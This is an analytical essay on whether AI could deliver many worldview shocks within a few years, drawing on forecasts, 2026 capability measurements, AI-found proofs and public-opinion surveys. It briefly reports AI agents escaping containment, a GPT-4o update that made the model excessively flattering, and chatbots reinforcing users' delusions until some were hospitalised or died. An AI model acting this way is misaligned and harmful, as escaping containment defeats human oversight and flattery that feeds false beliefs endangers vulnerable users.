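resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Resistance is 1 if the index does not fall and 0 if it falls to zero. Resilience is 1 if the index recovers fully and 0 if there is no recovery. If the index drops from 100 to 60 and climbs back to 90, resistance is 1 − 80/140, or about 0.43, and resilience is 80/50 − 1, or 0.6.

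The frequency of downturns was the best predictor of both measures, and it had a larger effect on resistance than on the other. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups. Riris and colleagues speculate that survivors passed on what they had learned about the land and built stronger ties with their neighbours.

Their frequency measure gives some reason for caution. They describe each downturn's score as its number in the region's sequence divided by its duration. A region's fourth downturn scores 80 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 8 if it lasted 500. Short downturns may tend to be shallow anyway, so part of the correlation could come from the formula rather than from learning.

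Even if people did learn, the result is weak evidence about worldviews. A region's index can recover fully after its inhabitants have changed their gods, language and rulers, or after newcomers have replaced them. The timescale is also far too coarse to detect a change like Hawaii's abolition of the kapu, which took seven months. The median downturn lasted 98 years, or about four generations. The cause of 65 of the 154 downturns is unclear, and the most common known cause was drought, which tends to return in a similar form. Knowing how to store grain helps in the next drought, but it is less clear what the Crow could have learned from earlier hardships about living without buffalo or war.

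This kind of learning also takes time between shocks, as absorption does in the backlog model. Recovery in numbers takes time too, since the index was still below its starting level at the end of 86% of the downturns, and a new downturn often began before recovery was complete. The study therefore gives no reason to expect people to grow tougher when shocks come without a break.

An archaeological study that does cover changes of belief is less encouraging. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) uses yearly records of building activity in the American Southwest over eight centuries. In that time Pueblo societies went through five transformations, each with new beliefs, social practices and styles of art. Before four of the five, the record shows signs that society was becoming more fragile. Experience of earlier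 upheavals did not stop these communities from becoming vulnerable to the next.

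## Whether AI will deliver many worldview shocks in a few years

The large shocks of the sixteenth century reached Europe about 28 years apart on average. AI could shorten that interval a great deal. The philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse expect it to produce a century of progress in a decade, counting new ideas as well as new technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, rest this on three premises:

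1. The amount of research that AI systems can do is growing far faster than the amount that humans do.
2. Once AI matches human researchers, this growth will bring about a century of progress in ten years or less.
3. Human decision-making will not keep up.

They don't claim that fast progress is worse than slow progress, only that it brings problems of its own.

### The arithmetic of a century in a decade

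MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power needed to run an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Multiplying these two trends, they estimate that the number of equally capable AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate.

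The argument also depends on AI catching up with human researchers, because something tiny can grow very fast for a while without ever mattering. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to catch up within two decades and could do so well within one.

The second premise depends on how much progress the extra research buys. They allow for two kinds of diminishing returns. Discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones, and people working at the same time get in one another's way. Economists often write this as

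growth rate of technology = θ × R^λ / A^β

where R is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and θ is a constant. If β is above zero, later discoveries are harder. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles what they produce.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a model of this kind to calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to bring a century of progress. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer make training runs larger, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold over ten years.

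The conclusion holds under fairly large changes to the numbers. If research effort has grown steadily at 4% a year and λ is 1, the equation gives a requirement of about 900-fold, close to theirs. If λ is only 0.5, the requirement rises to about 27,000-fold, still far below ten million. The equation cannot show whether more thinking makes up for a shortage of experiments, because it treats all research effort as one quantity.

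### The years 1925 to 1935

To illustrate the pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 taking place by 1935. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts seven months. Astronauts reach the moon in 1929, and thirty former colonies become independent within a year.

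Faster discovery would cause trouble because people and institutions would not speed up with it. People would still need as long as before to read, argue and learn, and parliaments and courts would keep their timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Institutions can be slow even in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that American regulators held their key meeting on the first Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring at least fifteen days' public notice.

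The backlog model gives a rough idea of how this would affect absorption. Suppose a century contains ten equal shocks, and every twenty years a society absorbs half of what remains of each one. If the shocks are spread evenly over the century, the equivalent of 3.3 shocks remains unabsorbed just after the tenth. If they all come within a decade, the equivalent of 8.6 remains.

Ten may be too high a count. MacAskill and Moorhouse list dozens of developments from 1925 to 2025, but most would fail the three tests for a worldview shock. Linear programming is useful but did not challenge anyone's worldview. Gödel's theorems on the limits of mathematical proof are deep, but few people have heard of them. Nuclear weapons, the contraceptive pill, the internet and feminism are much better candidates. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also say in a footnote that a century in a decade may be an understatement,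 and that the ideas of the last thousand years might be a fairer comparison. Those include printing, Protestantism and evolution.

The speed-up would also be uneven. AI can make progress in mathematics, computer science and some of biology by reasoning or running simulations. Particle physics and drug development need slow or expensive experiments, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them to gain less. They argue that total progress is an average across fields, so it could still amount to a century's worth even if medicine made no progress.

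That answer is fair for total progress but weaker for worldview shocks. The atomic bomb needed uranium plants and the contraceptive pill needed trials on thousands of women, so a century's worth of progress made up mostly of theorems and software might contain far fewer shocks than the actual century did.

### Ignoring a truth when it arrives

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to uncover "radical new truths about the world", and accept that these could be destabilising, as heliocentrism and evolution were. But they suspect that under-reaction is the larger danger. Institutions are slow to change, some people profit from the old methods, and many may have learned to distrust any argument from an AI. Decision-makers would then go ahead with plans that a new discovery had shown to be mistaken.

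Europe's muted response to finding America gives some support to the view that societies under-react to major discoveries, but under-reaction is easy to identify only afterwards. Someone who hears a radical claim for the first time doesn't know whether it is true, and an AI that can argue fluently for anything gives people a good reason to be careful. Careful people can still be wrong, as Tycho Brahe was when he rejected a moving earth on respectable evidence.

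People may be less stubborn than this worry implies. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, a 2023 model, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. But those conversations moved people towards what most experts already thought, while accepting a radical new truth would mean moving away from it.

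### Measurements of AI progress in 2026

The first premise has held up well where researchers can measure it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 it was about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

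METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

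AI's abilities look more modest in ordinary work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's trend with OpenAI and Google data on the work their own staff give to AI. The extrapolated horizon for tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real tasks are messier than test tasks, and someone has to decide when they are finished. Naam used extrapolations, not horizons METR measured directly, so the comparison is better evidence about forecasts than about the tests.

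Evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR access to a large amount of internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

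In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

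The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Perhaps the situation had changed within weeks, or AI was helping a good deal without yet raising the overall rate. The October report is the better evidence because it relies on an index the company tracks over time, but it may already be out of date.

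A doubling would also fall well short of what the argument requires, since a century of progress would still take fifty years even if all of science went twice as fast. The argument depends on the acceleration continuing. In *Updates from METR report*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2026) says he now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then keep accelerating. Doubling the pace without running short of computing power counts against the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but it does not rule out a shortage later.

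### Hypotheses waiting for tests

Faster AI brings faster discovery only if the rest of the research process can keep up. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four to find and design the molecule and six to test it. If AI reduced the first part to almost nothing, the drug would still take six years, and the whole process would be only about 1.7 times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole speeds up by

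1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

To make the whole process ten times faster, AI would have to speed up steps that together take more than 90% of the time.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined records of 15 million interactions with Gemini, an inventory of specialised AI models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. About 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25% had a shrinking one. As some stages of research got easier, testing and checking became the bottleneck.

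Saving seven hours a week is useful, but it is far from enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. If a scientist works 45 hours a week and spends the seven saved hours on more of the same research, output rises by less than a fifth. The seven-hour figure comes from scientists' own estimates, in a study led by Google, which sells the tool. Measuring hours saved also leaves out the cases that matter most here, in which AI does something that no scientist could have done, however long they worked.

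Other evidence on how scientists use AI is consistent with this. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that more than half of the scientific messages an average academic sent to ChatGPT were for reading and writing. Of the scientists they surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but these scientists had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so their optimism is unsurprising.

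How quickly and cheaply results can be checked explains much of the difference between fields. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in mathematics, a computer can check a candidate solution almost as soon as it exists and at negligible cost. AI can therefore generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that work. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and gives researchers only part of the information they want.

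MacAskill and Moorhouse anticipated this objection. With so much thinking available, AI could design far better experiments, get more out of old data and replace some laboratory work with simulation. Companies would also have a strong incentive to build more laboratories and automate them. These changes would shorten the slow part of the process, but the laboratories would take time to build, and a trial of whether a drug prevents dementia would still have to wait for people to grow old. The evidence from 2026 supports a rapid speed-up in fields where results are easy to check, but not yet across science as a whole.

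### Slow organisations as a brake

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the abilities of the models will. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but not by themselves.

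Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need for safety. They want to know whether testing could safely become faster, and they think both enthusiasts and opponents of AI neglect such questions.

Both sides agree that people and institutions adapt slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse see this as the danger, because the world changes while decision-makers are still catching up. Kapoor and colleagues argue that it also slows the change itself, since most of it cannot happen until people adopt the technology. If hospitals take ten years to change how they work, patients and doctors have that long to get used to it.

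Slow organisations should delay technological shocks more than conceptual ones. A new machine changes little until people buy it, learn to use it and rewrite the rules around it. News of a finding can reach a billion people the day it is published, though they may not think about it much. Slow organisations may therefore delay a discovery's practical effects for some time without doing much to limit how many people hear about it.

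It is also unclear how long slow adoption would delay AI's effects. Companies adopt a tool faster when their competitors are using it, and AI can do some of the reorganising. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is more convincing for hospitals, schools and courts, where there are many historical examples of delay, such as Ogburn's case of industrial accidents. It is weaker for software and AI research, where one company can change its methods in a month.

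### The theorems of 2026

Mathematics is the field where AI has most clearly sped up discovery, so it is a good place to look for shocks. Three results from 2026 would have been remarkable no matter who found them.

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Most mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true, and many published theorems assumed it. The proof confirmed that expectation and secured those theorems, whereas a counterexample would have forced mathematicians to rebuild much of number theory. The proof has had little effect outside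 mathematics.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could break down and produce infinite speeds. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In November Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, relying heavily on AI, showed that this can also happen without an outside force. Terence Tao discusses their result in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

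This changes what people can believe about the equations more than about water. Real fluids are made of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast, so the equations must stop describing them before the predicted speed becomes infinite. Engineers already knew the equations were an idealisation, and they test their designs in wind tunnels.

The unit distance conjecture is the only one of the three where AI showed that experts had expected the wrong answer. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that, as points are added to a flat surface, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). But hardly any other belief depended on the conjecture.

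None of the three is a worldview shock. The first two have some depth within their own fields, the third has little, and all three score close to zero on reach and practical force. A hundred more theorems like these would greatly enrich mathematics without changing how most people see the world.

### The news that a machine found them

However, the fact that a machine found these proofs challenges the common assumption that machines can calculate but real discovery takes human insight. Other beliefs depend on that assumption, including ideas about what education is for, why experts deserve trust and what makes human beings special.

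That gives the news considerable depth. Its reach is growing too, since people who don't know what the Riemann hypothesis is can understand that a machine helped to prove it. Its practical force still varies by occupation. A plumber or a nurse can easily carry on as before, but mathematicians cannot, and some of them have reacted with alarm.

Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, which complicates the story. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge recalls that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". People can therefore cite the episode to keep the old assumption, because he guided the work, or to drop it, because Claude outpaced him near the end.

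In practice, this changes how people come to know things. Nobody can read 17 million lines of proof, so mathematicians have to trust the checking program, the people who maintain it and the few lines that state what the theorem claims. A 76,000-line version appeared within days, but even that is more than most mathematicians will ever read. In Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan's terms, this is more a shift in which sources deserve trust than a reassessment of what exists. Freud's mistake about Copernicus is a reason not to describe it mainly as a blow to human pride.

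This should count as a single shock. The second famous theorem proved by AI surprised people less than the first, and the tenth may hardly make the news. Counting each AI discovery as a separate worldview shock would therefore greatly exaggerate the backlog.

### Discoveries that would pass the tests

MacAskill and Moorhouse list consciousness, ethics, quantum gravity and decision theory among the subjects that people know they don't fully understand. They add that the most important conceptual advances may be ones nobody can foresee, as was true of many advances after 1925. The table gives rough judgements of how some possible discoveries rate on the three tests.

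| Possible discovery | Depth | Reach | Practical force | How people could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects or AI systems are conscious | High | High | High for farming, research and AI companies | No agreed test |
| A practice that nearly everyone accepts is gravely wrong | High | High if people listen | Low until laws or customs change | By argument only |
| Living cells can arise from simple chemicals | Moderate | High | Low at first | Slow laboratory work |
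| A theory that unites gravity with quantum physics | High for physicists | Low | Low | Very difficult experiments |
| A treatment can greatly slow ageing | Moderate | High | High for families, pensions and work | Long clinical trials |

Consciousness is the best candidate for a worldview shock. If a convincing theory showed that some AI systems can suffer, people would have to reconsider what a person is, what they may own and what counts as cruelty. But scientists have no agreed criteria for consciousness even in animals, and what an AI says about itself is poor evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that companies have commercial reasons both to build AIs that act as if they had feelings and to train AIs to deny having them.

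The shock might also come without a discovery. If millions of people grow attached to AI companions and believe the companions have feelings, legislators will have to respond whether or not philosophers have made progress on the question. That would be a technological shock, and slow research would not delay it.

A discovery in ethics would meet a different obstacle. Unlike a new drug, which works even on people who doubt it, a moral argument has no effect until somebody accepts it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people often keep their ethical and political views even when they cannot think of a counterargument. If AI produced a very strong argument in population ethics about what we owe to people who do not yet exist, under-reaction would probably be the most likely response.

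An explanation of the origin of life would make headlines, but many people could fit it into what they already believe. Those who think that God guided evolution could say that God guided the chemistry too. A laboratory experiment could also show only a way life might have begun, but not that it did begin that way on the early earth, so anyone who prefers another answer could still hold it.

A treatment for ageing would have the clearest practical effect, because it would change when people retire, inherit and have children. The brake described by Kapoor and colleagues would also be strongest here, since doctors would need many years of trials to know whether the treatment lengthened lives.

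### Open-ended questions

AI is currently weakest at the kind of question most likely to produce a conceptual shock. METR's November tests included tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when they designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. They see a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended work.

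The likely cause is how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. This works best when a program can immediately check whether an answer is right, as in programming and mathematics, but nobody can write such a program for theories of consciousness. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

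The gap may not last. Newsroom America reports that, by METR's standards, AI went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations within a year, with newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Forecasters have also been too cautious before. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded in March that forecasts made in January for the end of the year already looked much too low. Those forecasts were about software, though, where progress is easy to measure. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, so people may not know when AI has become good at them.

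Some open questions also have parts that researchers can check by computation or experiment. A theory of consciousness might predict what patients report under a new anaesthetic, and parts of decision theory are already mathematics. AI could make quick progress on these parts and leave people with a smaller, clearer disagreement about the rest.

Even if AI answered the rest correctly, nothing like the proof checker Lean would exist to verify the answers. If two AI systems disagreed about population ethics, people would need some way to decide which to believe, and if they consulted a third system, they would have to decide whether to believe that one. Catholics and Protestants had the same problem when they argued over the rule of faith. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI systems could earn trust through a good record on questions people can check, and that this trust might then extend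 to questions they cannot. METR's results give reason for caution, because models that can do a day's skilled programming still judge philosophical arguments less well than people do.

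## How publics and professions are responding to AI so far

People are already reacting to AI itself, and their reactions give an early indication of which of the three positions fits. If shocks compound, people who become unsure whether a machine can have a mind should also become less sure of other things, such as whom to believe. If shocks weaken one another, concern about one should fall as another draws people's attention. If pace is the main problem, unease should build as one advance follows another. The evidence is indirect because the existing surveys were not designed to tell these patterns apart, and most cover only the United States.

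### Philosophical vertigo

The most developed argument for compounding comes from Pollak and colleagues, two researchers in psychiatry and one in computing. In August 2026 they proposed the term "philosophical vertigo" for a loss of the stable ground people rely on when they decide what is real. It has three components:

- Ontological shock is a rapid reassessment of what kinds of things exist. Someone who has always divided the world into people and machines may not know where to put a chatbot.
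- Epistemic destabilisation is a loss of agreement about which sources to trust and what counts as evidence.
- Affective saturation is a pervasive feeling that everything is urgent and full of meaning, because huge but vague changes are about to happen.

None of these is new in itself. The claim is that they now occur together and reinforce one another.

People can reach this state by a public or a private pathway. The public one consists of news, advertising and conversation, and can affect people who never use AI. A family might see an advertisement for a household companion, hear a warning about faked voices, and watch a program do a month's work in seconds. The private pathway is long exchanges with a chatbot, which may change how people form beliefs as well as what they believe. A warm manner and a memory of past conversations can make a chatbot more persuasive. The two pathways may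 also strengthen each other, since someone who has heard serious people debate machine consciousness may be more likely to see a chatbot as a person after one remarkable conversation.

The argument about the web of concepts explains why several changes at once could be worse than the same changes one by one. Someone unsure only whether a chatbot understands can still ask what evidence would settle the matter and which experts to consult. If that person is also unsure about evidence and expertise, they have nothing settled to reason from. Pollak and colleagues add that it then becomes hard to tell whether the change is in the concept, the thing it refers to, or the rules for applying it.

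This is a hypothesis that draws heavily on clinical reports. Psychiatrists have described patients whose chatbots confirmed and elaborated false beliefs, in some cases until the patient was hospitalised or died. Some patients had no recorded history of severe mental illness. Pollak and colleagues treat these cases as "sentinel events", the visible extreme of milder changes throughout the population. But case reports cover only people who became ill, so they cannot show what is happening to everyone else. Shanahan works for Google's parent company, and the other two have received research funding from OpenAI, though these ties do not obviously favour the conclusion.

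The hypothesis is also difficult to disprove as it stands. Pollak and colleagues suggest that a flood of confident opinions may be a symptom of vertigo, just as confusion is. If both certainty and doubt count in its favour, almost any survey result will fit. A fair test would need predictions made in advance:

- Researchers could follow the same people for several years and ask how sure they are about what a mind is, what counts as evidence and which experts to trust. If the web argument is right, people who become less sure about one of these should soon become less sure about the others.
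- Heavy chatbot use and heavy exposure to AI news should together unsettle people more than the additive baseline predicts.
- Mild forms should be common and shade gradually into severe ones. If the patients instead form a separate group with familiar risk factors, they are not sentinels for anyone else.
- Psychiatric referrals should have risen after April 2025, when an OpenAI update made the GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Members of some online spiritual groups call that period a turning point, but nobody has yet measured a rise.

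### Beliefs about AI consciousness

The best series of surveys finds that people have not become more willing to see minds in machines. Widespread ontological shock should have made them more willing. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) compares 1,232 American adults surveyed in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, with 1,344 surveyed in November 2026.

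| Share of American adults who | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| think some current AIs are sentient | 18% | 17% |
| say sentient AIs would deserve respect | 75% | 64% |
| support welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59% | 51% |

The share of people who saw emotions and feelings in AI rose between 2021 and 2023, but by 2026 it had returned to its 2021 level. That fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that people mostly drift back to settled views. But each survey questioned different people, so the totals could look just as steady if many individuals had changed their minds in opposite directions.

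People have changed their minds more about what they would owe a sentient machine. By 2026, 69% supported a ban on creating sentient AI and 85% wanted AI to be subservient to humans. Janet Pauketat, who led the surveys, thinks Americans are reacting against the moral inclusion of sentient AIs "as if they were already here". This reaction is closer to what Pollak and colleagues call defensive rigidity, in which people hold more firmly to their existing categories, than to a loss of stable ground.

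Seventeen per cent is still about one adult in six. Pollak and colleagues cite YouGov polling that puts belief in conscious AI at around 10%, and the difference may be due to how the questions were worded. They point out that people who announce this belief, as the biologist Richard Dawkins did in May 2026, are often called deluded. Psychiatrists normally ask whether a patient's culture shares a strange belief before they call it a delusion, but this question is hard to answer when millions of people hold the belief and most others find it absurd.

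### Concern by age

Worry about AI has risen much more than belief that it is conscious. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 39 | 55 |
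| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 56 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 52 | 51 | 52 |

Pew changed its question after 2021, but the new wording does not explain the increase. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) includes results from a December 2022 survey that used the new wording and still found only 38% more concerned. Almost the whole rise therefore came in the next eight months, as chatbots became familiar. The share hardly changed over the following three years, although AI advanced a great deal.

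This is weak evidence against the idea that unease accumulates with each advance, because the question offers only three answers, and someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could not report becoming more worried. The total has held steady, but since 2023 concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

Pollak and colleagues suggested that young people, who grew up with talking software, would adapt more easily, while older people who came to see a mind in a machine would find the change more disturbing. Pew's figures do not test this, because people can worry about AI without being confused about what it is. Much of the worry seems to be about work. McClain and Park found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 61% in 2024. According to Pew Research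 Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026), older adults are more often unsure what AI will do.

If this lasts, generational replacement will not make Americans more comfortable with AI the way it did with evolution. Attitudes elsewhere may develop differently. Across the countries covered by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, but anxiety also rose.

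### Calm, compartments and indifference

Most Americans say they are worried about AI, and a growing share use it. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In a May survey reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 65% of adults had used a chatbot or similar model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

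Rainie and Anderson also found that 64% thought AI would undermine people's sense of purpose. The other 36% chose the opposite statement, which leaves nobody in the middle, so the 64% probably includes people with slight doubts as well as people in despair. Most people described their own use of AI in generally positive terms, saying for example that it had helped them learn new things. About half of users said they sometimes felt lazy when they used it. Of all adults, 16% expected that AI would never affect them significantly.

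Many people seem to consider AI more dangerous to society than to themselves. In *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40% of Americans rated generative AI as very or extremely risky for society, but 23% rated it that risky for themselves. People judge many other risks this way, so the gap may have little to do with AI. People also expect more good from some uses of AI than from others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 17% of 1,330 adults expected AI to be good for the country over the next decade, but 57% expected it to be good for medical research.

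Most everyday use of AI is also fairly mundane. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults conducted that February, about four in ten used chatbots to search for information, and 38% of workers used them on the job. One in ten used them for emotional support, and fewer did so for companionship. The most intense form of the private pathway affects a minority, though a tenth of American adults is more than 25 million people.

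Some people who look calm about AI may be resigned, and a survey could easily group them with people who aren't bothered by how fast it is developing. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a Minnesota truck driver who could picture self-driving trucks taking over his route and said there was nothing he could do to control it. It also quotes a woman in New Mexico who had several worries about AI but said that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

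An essay in UnHerd (2026) treats the public's calm as a bad sign. It describes newly released UFO files, talk of settling other planets, attempts to defeat ageing and the rise of AI as "ontological shocks" arriving at once, and says "we are numbing ourselves" to them. This is plausible, since people have limited attention. But nobody has found aliens or defeated ageing, so people may have sensibly decided to wait before reacting.

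The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic when AI agents escaped their containment and solved the most famous problems in mathematics. Now that both have happened, he sees people inventing a new threshold each time AI passes the last one. His complaint avoids the usual problem of judging under-reaction with hindsight, because people named the threshold in advance. But some of them may have had a good reason to move it, since they have also learned that a system can prove a great theorem and still be poor at other things.

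### Coping with the pace

People who build AI also have trouble keeping up. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and used computers to analyze millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They identified four difficulties: following the flow of new information, talking about AI with colleagues and family, deciding who is responsible for its effects, and weighing competing goals.

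Professionals dealt with these difficulties by using frames, which are ready-made ways of interpreting something, often borrowed from elsewhere. Three debates recurred in the material. The first, about method, was whether people design an AI's abilities or those abilities emerge as developers add computing power. The second, about mind, was whether AI is closer to an ordinary tool or a humanlike "digital mind". The third, about morality, was mainly whether to speed up AI development or slow it down.

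A frame saves time by letting people interpret news before they have studied it. Someone who regards AI as a tool can treat the latest model as simply a better tool. Sixteenth-century scholars did much the same when they identified America with Atlantis or Ophir. But a frame can also hide what is new, and Anthis and colleagues warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote once people have a default view.

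The study was meant to build a theory rather than test one, and its last interviews took place in 2023, long before AI agents could do a day's work. It therefore cannot show whether frames still help at the pace of change in 2026. Its lead author co-founded the Sentience Institute, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

### Mathematicians

Mathematicians were among the first to face several such changes within months. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated papers at once in October 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of the same long-standing conjecture in theoretical computer science. The next day, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he did not like alcohol much, but asked whether anyone could blame him for drinking.

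Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reported grief, anger and a desperate search for new ideas. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) called her essay an existential crisis. She wrote that machines had been better at sums for decades, but now they might be better at pure reasoning too.

The former mathematician David Bessis (2026) anticipated this in *Beyond the theorem economy*. In April he imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, and urged mathematicians to decide beforehand what they would say. On 18 November, two days before the real proof appeared, he told a packed lecture hall in Paris that something huge was over and would not come back.

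Much of the argument since then has been about what deserves credit. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who thinks the field is leaving a "heroic age" of lone geniuses for an industrial one in which exciting things are possible "but some things are being lost". He wants less prestige for solving a problem first and more for what he calls proof digestion, which means explaining, checking and publishing results, and eventually finding the right proof of each theorem rather than the first. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard's comment on the Riemann hypothesis, that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", shows why this matters.

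Mathematicians disagree about whether to welcome the flood of AI-generated results. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, compared this to the Cambridge professor G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had wanted his formulas. But Aaronson also thinks mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better, and he wants to keep human understanding at the centre of the field.

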